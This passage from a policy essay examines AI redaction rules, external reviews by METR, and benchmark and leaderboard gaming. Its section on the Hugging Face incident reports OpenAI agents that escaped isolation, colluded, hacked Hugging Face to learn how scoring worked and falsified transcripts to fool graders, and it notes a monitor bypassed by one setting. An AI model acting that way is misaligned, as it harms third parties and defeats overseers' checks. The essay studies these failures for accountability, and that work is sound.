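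Privacy is a good reason to remove names and personal conversations, but rarely a reason to withhold a finding. Anthropic could report what it found in its contractors' 133 million exchanges without identifying any contractor.

Companies also redact material to meet legal obligations, which in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) include contracts with third parties. Because a company chooses its contracts, unlike the export control laws it must follow, it could create its own reason for secrecy by signing a confidentiality clause.

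### Three sets of redaction rules

The rules differ most in who gets to see the missing material.

| | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted reasons | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with law | Keeping safeguards effective, protecting sensitive commercial information | Legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety, privacy, and others it does not list |
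| What the public learns about a redaction | Its character and justification, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | The Code requires no explanation | That it exists, usually with a brief reason |
| Who has the full text | The developer, which must keep it for five years | The AI Office, unless national security law prevents it | At least 200 employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust; outside reviewers in some cases |

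SB 53 allows fewer reasons for withholding information than the EU Code, and a redaction must be necessary to protect one of the listed interests. But no official routinely compares the full report with the published one, so a developer that interpreted "trade secret" too broadly might never have to justify it. Under the EU Code, officials can compare the two, but the public summary doesn't have to show where the developer removed something.

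Anthropic's policy relies partly on employees who read the full report and can object if they think the public version hides too much. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance. It then reduced that commitment to at least 200 people, because some material is both important to its risk assessment and too sensitive to share so widely. Other staff still get a version with minimal redactions. The change is understandable in a growing company, but fewer people can now notice a bad redaction.

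### A hard case: the cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they described the flaws as mathematical and said they had always existed. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public and no effect on the newer US "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics. They had told the US government first and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They did not name the algorithms, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries.

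The case for withholding the methods is strong because anyone who had them might be able to attack systems still in use. Replacing those systems takes time, and the two companies don't expect to finish switching until the first half of 2027. Anthropic was more open in July about two other attacks, which it described in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Those attacks weakened a proposed signature scheme and a simplified version of a common cipher, and neither affected systems in use. A rule based on public safety would also recommend publishing the harmless findings and withholding the dangerous ones.

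It is harder to say whether the companies should have named the algorithms. The names would help a bank decide what to replace first, but attackers could also use them to decide where to look. Defenders can follow the advice to adopt the new standards without knowing the names, which weakens the case for publishing them. Some people still can't judge their own exposure, however. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that Bitcoin's signatures depend on a type of mathematics called elliptic curves, and that the companies did not say whether the flaws affect it.

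The public-safety argument for withholding is weakest for the dates. The date of a discovery would probably not help anyone break a cipher, though it might help rivals work out how fast the companies' models are improving. Publishing the dates would also let outsiders check the claim that the companies reported the flaws "promptly".

After a briefing from the US National Security Agency (NSA), the chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and posed no immediate threat, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). This gave the public outside support for the finding, but not for the companies' account of how they handled it.

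Official secrecy also caused confusion. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, but a statement it issued with two other agencies that day found no immediate and widespread threat. According to The Rupture Brief, Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. The agencies could have explained how a threat can be significant but not immediate without revealing anything about the methods.

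Anthropic's policy might not have required even the announcement. When Anthropic finds that an internal model is unusually risky, it has to publish an analysis between Risk Reports only if the risk concerns misalignment or automated research, and an ability to break encryption falls under neither.

### Testing, reviewing and auditing

Outside testers, reviewers and auditors can check what the public can't see. In the earlier example of a model that completed 70 of 100 break-in tasks, a tester would run the model on break-in tasks to see whether that score is about right. A reviewer would read the developer's report and judge whether the score and the safeguards together support the conclusion that serious harm is unlikely. An auditor would check whether the company added the safeguards it promised in its framework.

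A company can pass one of these checks and fail another, so "independently evaluated" means little until the developer says what the outsiders examined.

Testing is the most common kind of check. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments can confirm a developer's claims and add expertise the developer lacks. But testers usually work under terms the developer sets. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes one arrangement in which testers could publish their work after the company reviewed and possibly redacted it, and another in which the company wrote its own summary of the testers' findings.

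Testers also usually reach the model through the same kind of connection that customers use. Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that this access reveals little about risks inside the company, which depend on what its own agents can access and who is watching them. A METR employee working on Anthropic's premises in March 2026 found that changing a single setting let an agent's activity bypass the monitor entirely. METR thought some of the flaws would have been very hard to spot without knowing how Anthropic's systems work.

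Auditing can go deeper. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it broadly, to include verifying a developer's claims and judging its practices against a standard, with secure access to non-public information. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Knowing the level lets a reader judge how much confidence to place in a clean result.

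### Anthropic's external review procedure

Anthropic calls its procedure for reviewing Risk Reports an experiment, because no established organisations or methods exist for this work. Its policy requires a full review only when the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public version is so heavily redacted that readers could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy, the board or the Trust can decide that the redactions are that extensive.

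This is a narrow trigger. If Anthropic's models fell short of automating research, the company could remove most of its evidence about biological weapons without having to get a review. Since April 2026, the Trust has had the power to fill this gap by requesting a review of all or part of any Risk Report, but that review may be private.

Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting the board, and the Trust must approve them. Reviewers need experience of testing for dangerous capabilities and knowledge of how such tests can mislead. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The same rule applies to the people doing the review and their superiors, who also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Reviewers also shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income and reputation.

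Every section of the report must go to at least one reviewer, with only the redactions Anthropic needs to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic may divide the sections among several reviewers. This lets a biologist review the biology, but it could mean that nobody outside the company reads the whole report. The policy also entitles reviewers to much less than a tester or auditor might want. They receive the report and some answers to their questions, but have no general right to inspect the company's systems or records.

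The timing of the review is also a weakness. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers after the chief executive has approved it, within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust. It then asks for public comments within 30 days, so a serious objection could appear about five weeks after the approval. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

Reviewers publish their own findings. They must withhold confidential information, such as a model's size or cost, but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. They also assess how extensive the redactions are, whether the stated reasons are sound, whether the balance between secrecy and openness is reasonable, and whether anything hidden matters to their disagreements with the report. The last assessment is especially useful to the public because it shows whether a dispute depends on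 redacted evidence.

Separately, Anthropic commissions a third party about once a year to check whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. This audit could establish that the required people approved a report on time, but not that their approval was justified.

### What METR disputed

METR has completed reviews of at least four Anthropic reports or sections of reports, the latest on the misalignment section of the August report. It started with the pilot report on sabotage risk in October 2025 (METR, 2025). For that review, METR saw redacted and unredacted drafts and got further evidence in writing and in conversation. It found the redactions justified on balance and agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk. Both the report and the review went through several revisions, which probably improved them but also meant that METR to some extent helped edit the report it was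 reviewing.

METR (2026) next reviewed the February sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and its March revision. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but was concerned that the model's ability to recognise tests weakened the evidence about its alignment, and that Anthropic might have missed some misaligned behaviour.

In its third review, METR disputed the argument in the February Risk Report's section on automated research. METR had seen five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. But its main objection, about a speed-up short of full automation, concerned reasoning that any reader could follow. Access to unpublished material mattered less here than having a reviewer with the time and expertise to examine the argument. Anthropic then planned changes to the report, and METR took these into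 account in an updated review.

A reviewer who starts from a company's argument may overlook a threat that the company left out. METR avoided this problem in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by making its own assessment of the risk from internal AI use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies answered METR's detailed questionnaire. METR had more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations.

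### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside account of what they did.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack, and many knew it was outside their assigned task.

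The agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks, but they believed the scoring software would also check how they had obtained the answers. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and its understanding is that OpenAI had never switched on that check.

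Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined, apparently to test whether they could. They were mostly trying to fool the scoring software. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Greenblatt, who took part in the investigation for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, attributes about 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. The main model involved was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

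Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers and received the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the internal model, which OpenAI had also made unavailable to its own researchers.

The visits show why it matters who selects the evidence. On the first two, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR described the gaps in this material, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board. METR estimates that it ended up with a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

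The material was far too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. These agents ran mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. The agents made errors that the team did not catch for some time, and METR expects others remain. METR found no sign that the agents were lying, but one played down plainly malicious behaviour. Using another company's model as a second check would have reduced the risk of a shared blind spot.

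METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. These did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach or the company's plans to prevent another. They also excluded the agents' earlier use of message boards, which went back to May, and their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI says it engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. METR did not see that report before publication or check its claims. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's account of the whole incident is 37 pages long, while METR's account, which mainly covers one week, is 91 pages long.

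The public therefore has good outside evidence of how the agents behaved, but much weaker evidence of why OpenAI failed to stop them. California's suit against OpenAI over the intrusion may reveal more.

### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

Outside scrutiny does little for safety if companies ignore the results. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) identifies 1,120 distinct findings in 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports date from March 2023 to August 2026.

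The researchers then narrowed these to 211 adverse findings about identifiable models or developers that might pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For each one, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and linked it to the finding.

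They found no such response to 154 of the 179, or 86 per cent. They documented some uptake in public policy slightly more often, for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86 per cent is better understood as the share of significant risks for which outsiders can't tell what happened, not the share that companies ignored. A company would count as not having responded if it fixed a fault quietly, which security teams sometimes have good reason to do, or announced a fix without crediting the evaluator. This is still a serious problem, because a hospital that reads about a weakness in a model needs to know whether it has been fixed.

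Companies could close much of this gap with little effort by publishing a list of outside findings, with the date and nature of each response. If a fix had to stay secret, they could ask the evaluator to confirm that it worked.

### Whether reviewers are independent

Critics argue that a reviewer who depends on a developer's money or permission can't be independent. METR's Hugging Face investigation is a good test of this objection because METR took no payment. It did accept free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000, but used it for the investigation itself. METR's dependence on OpenAI's permission was a greater problem, because OpenAI decided whom to admit, set the dates under investigation, and could redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the work.

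Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* objected to these terms. One argued that no other industry would call the report independent, since METR's access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill. METR partly concedes this, writing that its awareness that it might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its substantive conclusions.

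There are reasons to believe those conclusions. Many are unflattering to OpenAI, and METR said at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to them except where noted. METR has also published disagreements in its reviews of Anthropic. The objection is stronger when applied to scope, because even honest investigators could not report on safeguards they had agreed not to assess.

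A developer can also refuse access. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, notes that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman has since made a similar promise, but either company could withdraw its commitment.

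Charnock and colleagues propose terms that would make such promises more credible. Evaluators would get any information they asked for unless the company gave a specific reason to refuse. They would publish detailed reports at least every three months and keep editorial control. The company could redact only narrowly defined sensitive material, and evaluators would say whether any redaction affected their conclusions. They would take serious unresolved concerns to the board and, if that failed, to a government body. METR has separately called for independent investigations into the root causes of serious incidents, as described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

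Embedding evaluators in a company also has drawbacks. They may come across trade secrets unrelated to safety, and staff may move awkward conversations to places where evaluators can't see them. People who share an office for a year may also become reluctant to embarrass one another. Rotating the evaluators would help, as would a waiting period before they could take a job at the company.

A developer can refuse to sign a contract, however good its terms. A legal right of entry would remove that choice, as it does in nuclear power and banking. The EU has moved partway towards this since August 2026, when the European Commission became able to demand documents from developers and run its own evaluations of their models. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies. Illinois will make an audit compulsory from 2028, but the developer will hire the auditor, which may worry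 that a harsh report would lose it the next contract. The same problem could affect the auditors that companies have promised to hire under a White House accord. It would be smaller if a public body chose the auditor and collected the fee from the developer.

But few people outside the companies have the skills for this work, so a regulator might assign an auditor who understood much less than METR does. Governments could start by keeping a list of qualified organisations and choosing from it. Charnock and colleagues would also require the developer to publish a reply to each assessment, saying which recommendations it will adopt, and to report its progress later. Outsiders would then have a public record of the responses that the Belfer researchers could not find.

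## How benchmarks and leaderboards put pressure on developers

Outside evaluators often publish findings about one model at a time, which a developer can ignore without many customers noticing. A poor benchmark result is harder to ignore because a benchmark scores models on a fixed set of tasks, allowing direct comparison with rivals. A leaderboard ranks models by these scores or by users' votes. A developer near the bottom may improve its model because it worries about what customers, staff, investors and officials will think. This reputational pressure can work without any law, but only if several conditions are met.

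### From a score to a changed model

A benchmark improves a product only if five things happen in order. Scorecards that grade companies instead of models rely on much the same sequence.

| Step | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A test yields a score | The tasks represent something that matters, and the scoring is accurate | The model has seen the questions or finds a way to cheat |
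| A ranking makes the score visible | Readers can see the score beside rivals' scores from the same conditions | An average over many tests hides it |
| An audience cares | Customers, investors, staff or officials use the score in a decision | They decide on price, speed or a different score |
| The developer expects a gain or loss | The expected effect on its business outweighs the cost of a fix | The fix would lower a more prominent score |
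| The developer changes the model | The fix reaches the version that people use | The developer improves only the version it submits, or only its answers to the test |

If each step had an 80 per cent chance of succeeding after the previous one succeeded, the whole sequence would succeed about a third of the time.

Developers clearly expect to gain from good scores, because they advertise them. OpenAI called *GPT-6 Astra* the world's most intelligent and aligned model on its launch page, and its first figures included 98 per cent on a mathematics test, 99.9 per cent on a reasoning test and 100 per cent on a hacking test. Journalists then used independent scores to check the company's claims. LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article in the French trade press, reported that two testing firms, Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, had found no major advance.

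It is less clear how much investors care about rankings. On 28 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in Artificial Analysis's overall ranking. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported its quarterly results a few hours later, and its shares fell by more than 10 per cent at one point in after-hours trading. A Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Carbon并登顶Artificial Analysis智能指数，Alphabet三季度自由现金流为负* (2026), attributes the fall to weak advertising revenue and worsening cash flow. First place may have helped the share price a little, but not enough to offset the bad financial news.

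### Guessing on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark run by Artificial Analysis, tests models with factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. A model that lacks the knowledge to answer can abstain. When it launched the benchmark in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that rewarding correct answers without penalizing wrong ones encourages developers to train models that attempt every question.

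The firm therefore publishes a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as follows:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports a rate of 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The rate is calculated from the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and is the share to which it gives a wrong answer rather than a partial answer or none. If each model failed to answer 400 questions correctly, GPT-6.2 Astra would give 236 wrong answers and Gemini 4 Argon would give 16.

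The hallucination rate does not show how often a model is wrong overall, because a model that knows more has fewer questions left to guess at. The table uses the October results to show how three models would do on 100 questions. The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 follow from its hallucination rate and its net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Published net score |
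|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 48 |

*Rows may not add up exactly because of rounding.*

Argon and Opus 5.5 have similar net scores, but Opus gives many more correct answers and many more wrong ones. A researcher who checks every answer might prefer Opus. Argon would be safer for a patient who asks about a medicine and has nobody to check the reply.

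Despite its high hallucination rate, GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, behind Claude Fable 5.2. The index combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The firm gives 10 per cent of the weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5 per cent to avoiding hallucination. The 55-point gap in hallucination rate between Astra and Argon is therefore worth only 2.75 points on the index. Astra scored about 62 overall, while Argon had scored 50 in October.

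GPT-6 Astra, the previous version, had a hallucination rate of 50 per cent. The increase to 59 per cent lowered the new model's index score by about half a point, but the score still rose five points overall. Readers could also easily miss the increase, because the firm's announcement doesn't mention hallucination in its five main takeaways and gives the 59 per cent figure further down, beside a chart.

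This suggests that general capability counts for more than admitting ignorance in the ranking, and perhaps in OpenAI's decisions. It does not show why the rate rose. A model trained to guess less might also attempt fewer difficult tasks, and Artificial Analysis accepts that in coding it is useful to try things that might fail. The possible gain of 2.75 points is not trivial, since only one point separated Carbon from Opus 5.5.

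OpenAI had reduced the rate before, from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on an older set of questions (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The test had been part of Artificial Analysis's index since January, when the firm introduced the version that *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes. The timing is consistent with reputational pressure, but it is weak evidence because OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the higher rate, after January.

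Users' complaints may influence developers more than a hallucination score does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports mostly negative feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra. He finds that the model is good at producing what an AI grader would like but often fails to work out what the user wanted. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the model, he said the company had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with" and would prioritise it.

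The choice of tests also affects the overall ranking. In September, Artificial Analysis gave Argon and GPT-6 Astra the same index score, 53. In late October, after replacing several of the tests and changing the weights, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored GPT-6 Astra at 57 and Argon at 50. A rival index from the research group Epoch AI shows a similar effect within a single ranking. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind on software engineering. A customer who wants a model for one purpose should therefore look at the relevant test before the overall rank.

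### AILuminate and HELM Safety

Some benchmarks measure safety directly. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers, launched AILuminate in December 2024 to test how chat models respond to prompts in 12 hazard categories. The categories include violent crime, child sexual exploitation, self-harm, weapons capable of mass casualties, hate, privacy and unqualified professional advice. MLCommons published about 12,000 practice prompts and kept a similar number secret for official tests. Other language models judge whether each response breaks the benchmark's rules.

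Most AILuminate grades compare a model with a reference based on small models that anyone can download. If the reference breaks the rules on 2 per cent of prompts, the grades work out as follows:

| Grade | Share of responses that break the rules |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% (fixed) |
| Very good | Below 1% |
| Good | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | Above 6% |

In the launch results, no model received an "excellent" grade. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku were "very good", GPT-4o was "good", and OLMo, a research model from the non-profit institute Ai2, was "poor". These broad grades are easy to understand but create uneven pressure. On the figures above, a developer could cut its failures from 0.9 to 0.2 per cent without improving its grade, whereas a cut from 1.1 to 0.9 per cent would raise the grade from "good" to "very good".

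Most of the launch prompts were straightforward requests, which are easier for a model to handle safely than a determined attack. In October 2025 MLCommons published a draft benchmark that used jailbreaks, and the average safety score across 39 text models fell by about 20 percentage points. This result is more relevant than the original grade for a customer that expects hostile users.

HELM Safety, which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models launched in November 2024, combines five existing tests. Three consist mainly of harmful requests, one tests for social bias, and XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. This check is useful because a model that refused everything would do very well on AILuminate, even though it would be no help to users.

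HELM Safety reports a score from 0 to 1 for each test and averages them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first among the 24 models at launch. The average can hide a serious weakness. A model that scores 1.0 on four tests and 0.5 on the fifth gets 0.9, the same as a model that scores 0.9 on all five. Stanford also publishes the separate scores, which readers can use to check for such weaknesses.

Developers have since replaced the models that led each benchmark's launch results. Both benchmarks also focus on what a model writes in short exchanges, so a good score would not show whether an agent might break into another company's systems during a long task, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

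### Evidence that public scores change products

The best evidence that publishing scores can change products predates today's chatbots. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that classified people in photographs as male or female. They used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. *Gender Shades* (2018) reported that all three products made the most errors on darker-skinned women.

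Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini followed this up in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). In August 2018 they used the same photographs to test the companies' updated products and those of Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not covered. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | Named in the first study? | 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
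| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

The companies named in *Gender Shades* all improved greatly, and by August 2018 even the worst of them did better than Amazon and Kairos, which the paper had not named. Amazon and Kairos could also have read the paper and fixed the same fault, which suggests that being named mattered. However, Raji and Buolamwini had no 2017 results for Amazon or Kairos, so those two might have improved just as much from a worse start. Five companies are also too few to rule out other differences between them as the explanation.

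The study is still strong evidence that publicity can work under favourable conditions. The fault was embarrassing and easy to explain, and the named companies could reduce it without making their products worse for other people. Their overall error rates fell too. But developers have less reason to reduce a chatbot's guessing if customers would then complain that it answers fewer questions. An improvement on clear portraits of politicians also may not carry over to blurred security footage.

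### Testing many versions and publishing one

A developer can improve its position on a leaderboard without improving its product. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues examined Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site let some developers test several versions of a model privately and publish the score of only one. The researchers found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

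This practice lets developers benefit from luck. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and chance typically shifts each measured score by about 10 points. The highest of the 27 scores will then be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a model from the AI company Cohere under different names, and the copies scored 17 points apart.

Arena's operators replied that they publish a score only for the model a developer releases, and that new votes gradually correct a score that started high by chance. This answers part of the objection, but new votes would not remove the advantage of trying 27 different styles and choosing the one voters like best. Many of the researchers had an interest in the outcome because they worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, but outsiders can judge the statistical argument without trusting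 them.

A leaderboard can influence a model other than the one that people can download. When Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it cited the Arena score of an experimental version tuned for conversation, which had ranked second. The version that Meta released to developers later ranked 32nd.

Singh and colleagues propose that Arena stop developers from withdrawing scores, limit each developer to a few private versions at a time, such as three, and disclose which models it removes. A ban on withdrawing scores would probably help most, because readers could then see how many attempts a developer had made. Leaderboards should also accept a score only if the public can use the exact version that was tested.

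### Safety scores that rise with capability

A model's safety score can rise even if its developer has done no safety work. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested how closely safety benchmarks track general ability. They combined each model's results on several capability tests into a single score, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. They then measured how strongly this score correlated with results on each safety benchmark.

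For TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the correlation with general capability was about 0.8, so a model's capability rank accounts for about 64 per cent of the variation in its rank on the safety test. A developer could train a larger model and present the resulting rise in its TruthfulQA score as progress on safety. The paper uses "safetywashing" for capability gains that companies describe as safety gains.

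WMDP, a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, was one exception. More capable models were less safe by this measure because they knew more. Developers cannot expect ordinary progress to solve that problem, so a safer result on WMDP is better evidence of deliberate safety work.

A safety score can be valid even if it correlates highly with capability. If a more capable model repeats fewer myths, its users are better off. But developers already have strong commercial reasons to improve capability, so a ranking that mostly measures capability adds little pressure to do anything else. Ren and colleagues recommend that designers of safety benchmarks report the correlation with capability and concentrate on problems that general progress will not fix.

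Later work supports this recommendation. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that many do not clearly define what they set out to measure, including broad qualities such as harmlessness. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) shows that measuring accuracy and hallucination separately can help. Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39 per cent of its questions correctly, but their hallucination rates were 64 and 81 per cent respectively, a difference that an accuracy score alone would have missed. Gemini 4 Carbon answered more questions correctly than Argon but had a higher hallucination rate.

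### Training to the test

Developers can raise a score by preparing a model for the test without improving it elsewhere. Sometimes this happens by accident, when published questions end up in the training data. Developers can also deliberately train on similar questions. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that the industry knows much more about raising scores than about choosing what to measure.

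Singh and colleagues measured how much this kind of preparation could help. They trained versions of a model on different amounts of Chatbot Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of difficult prompts drawn from the same site. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70 per cent increased the win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The model did not improve on a separate test of general knowledge, which suggests it had mainly learned what Arena's users like.

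Access to such data was also unequal. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about 20 per cent of the site's data, while 83 models with public weights had together received about 30 per cent. They recommended that Arena distribute users' comparisons among models more fairly.

Keeping questions secret is the most common defence against training to the test. Artificial Analysis now bases 60 per cent of its Intelligence Index on tests with private questions or answers. The firm compared 86 models on the public and private parts of AA-Omniscience and found an average difference of only 0.2 points. This is good evidence that models had not simply memorised the public answers. However, the comparison would not reveal training on questions of the same type, because that would raise both scores.

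Outsiders cannot check private benchmark questions for mistakes. Testers also normally have to send the questions to the developer's servers to get a model's answers. A developer that kept those records could learn the questions, so testers need an agreement that it will delete the records or not use them for training.

Another remedy is to write new questions after the developer has finished training the model. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability, it worried that the model's training data included the older software flaws in existing benchmarks, so it also built a test from flaws found in the previous three months. But replacing questions makes it harder to track progress over time. After Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience to remove questions that had become too easy, most models scored lower even though they had not become worse.

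Keeping questions secret does not prevent a model from cheating during the test. Bengio and colleagues report that models have exploited loopholes in evaluations more often. One coding test in the Intelligence Index uses software to check each attempt for signs that the model looked up the solution, and gives the attempt zero if it did. Testers can also read a sample of attempts, which may reveal tricks the software misses.

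### Set-ups adapted to one developer

A model's score also depends on the software that connects it to the test. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize, places a model in interactive environments without telling it the rules or the goal. The benchmark tests planning, memory and exploration (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). In the standard set-up, the model can carry forward notes it chooses to keep (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). ARC Prize has also run OpenAI's models in a set-up adapted for them.

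| Model | Standard set-up | Set-up adapted for OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Changing the set-up raised the scores by about 30 to 37 points, while moving to the newer model raised the standard score by less than eight. Readers who compare OpenAI's 100 per cent with a rival's standard score could mistake a difference in software for a difference between models.

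There is a reasonable case for adapted set-ups, because customers also use models with software that suits them, and a standard set-up can underestimate what a model can do. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) goes too far in its headline, because the model still had to solve the tasks. Scores from both set-ups are useful, but only the standard set-up allows models to be compared under the same conditions.

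ARC Prize published both scores for GPT-6 Astra, but EconoTimes (2026) points out that OpenAI still featured the higher one in its announcement. Organisations that run benchmarks could go further by requiring developers to quote both scores together and letting every developer submit an adapted set-up for a separate ranking.

Undisclosed differences in test set-ups are a wider problem. *Evaluation Cards* examined more than 100,000 published results and found that 96.5 per cent of the distinct combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the test. For 98.2 per cent of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one organisation had reported a score. Where several had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5 per cent threshold in about half of cases. The Evaluation Cards scheme flags missing settings and known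 differences between set-ups, with a similar aim to the reporting standards for dangerous-capability tests. Leaderboard operators could go further and refuse to rank a score until the developer discloses how it ran the test.

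## How safety rankings of companies put pressure on developers

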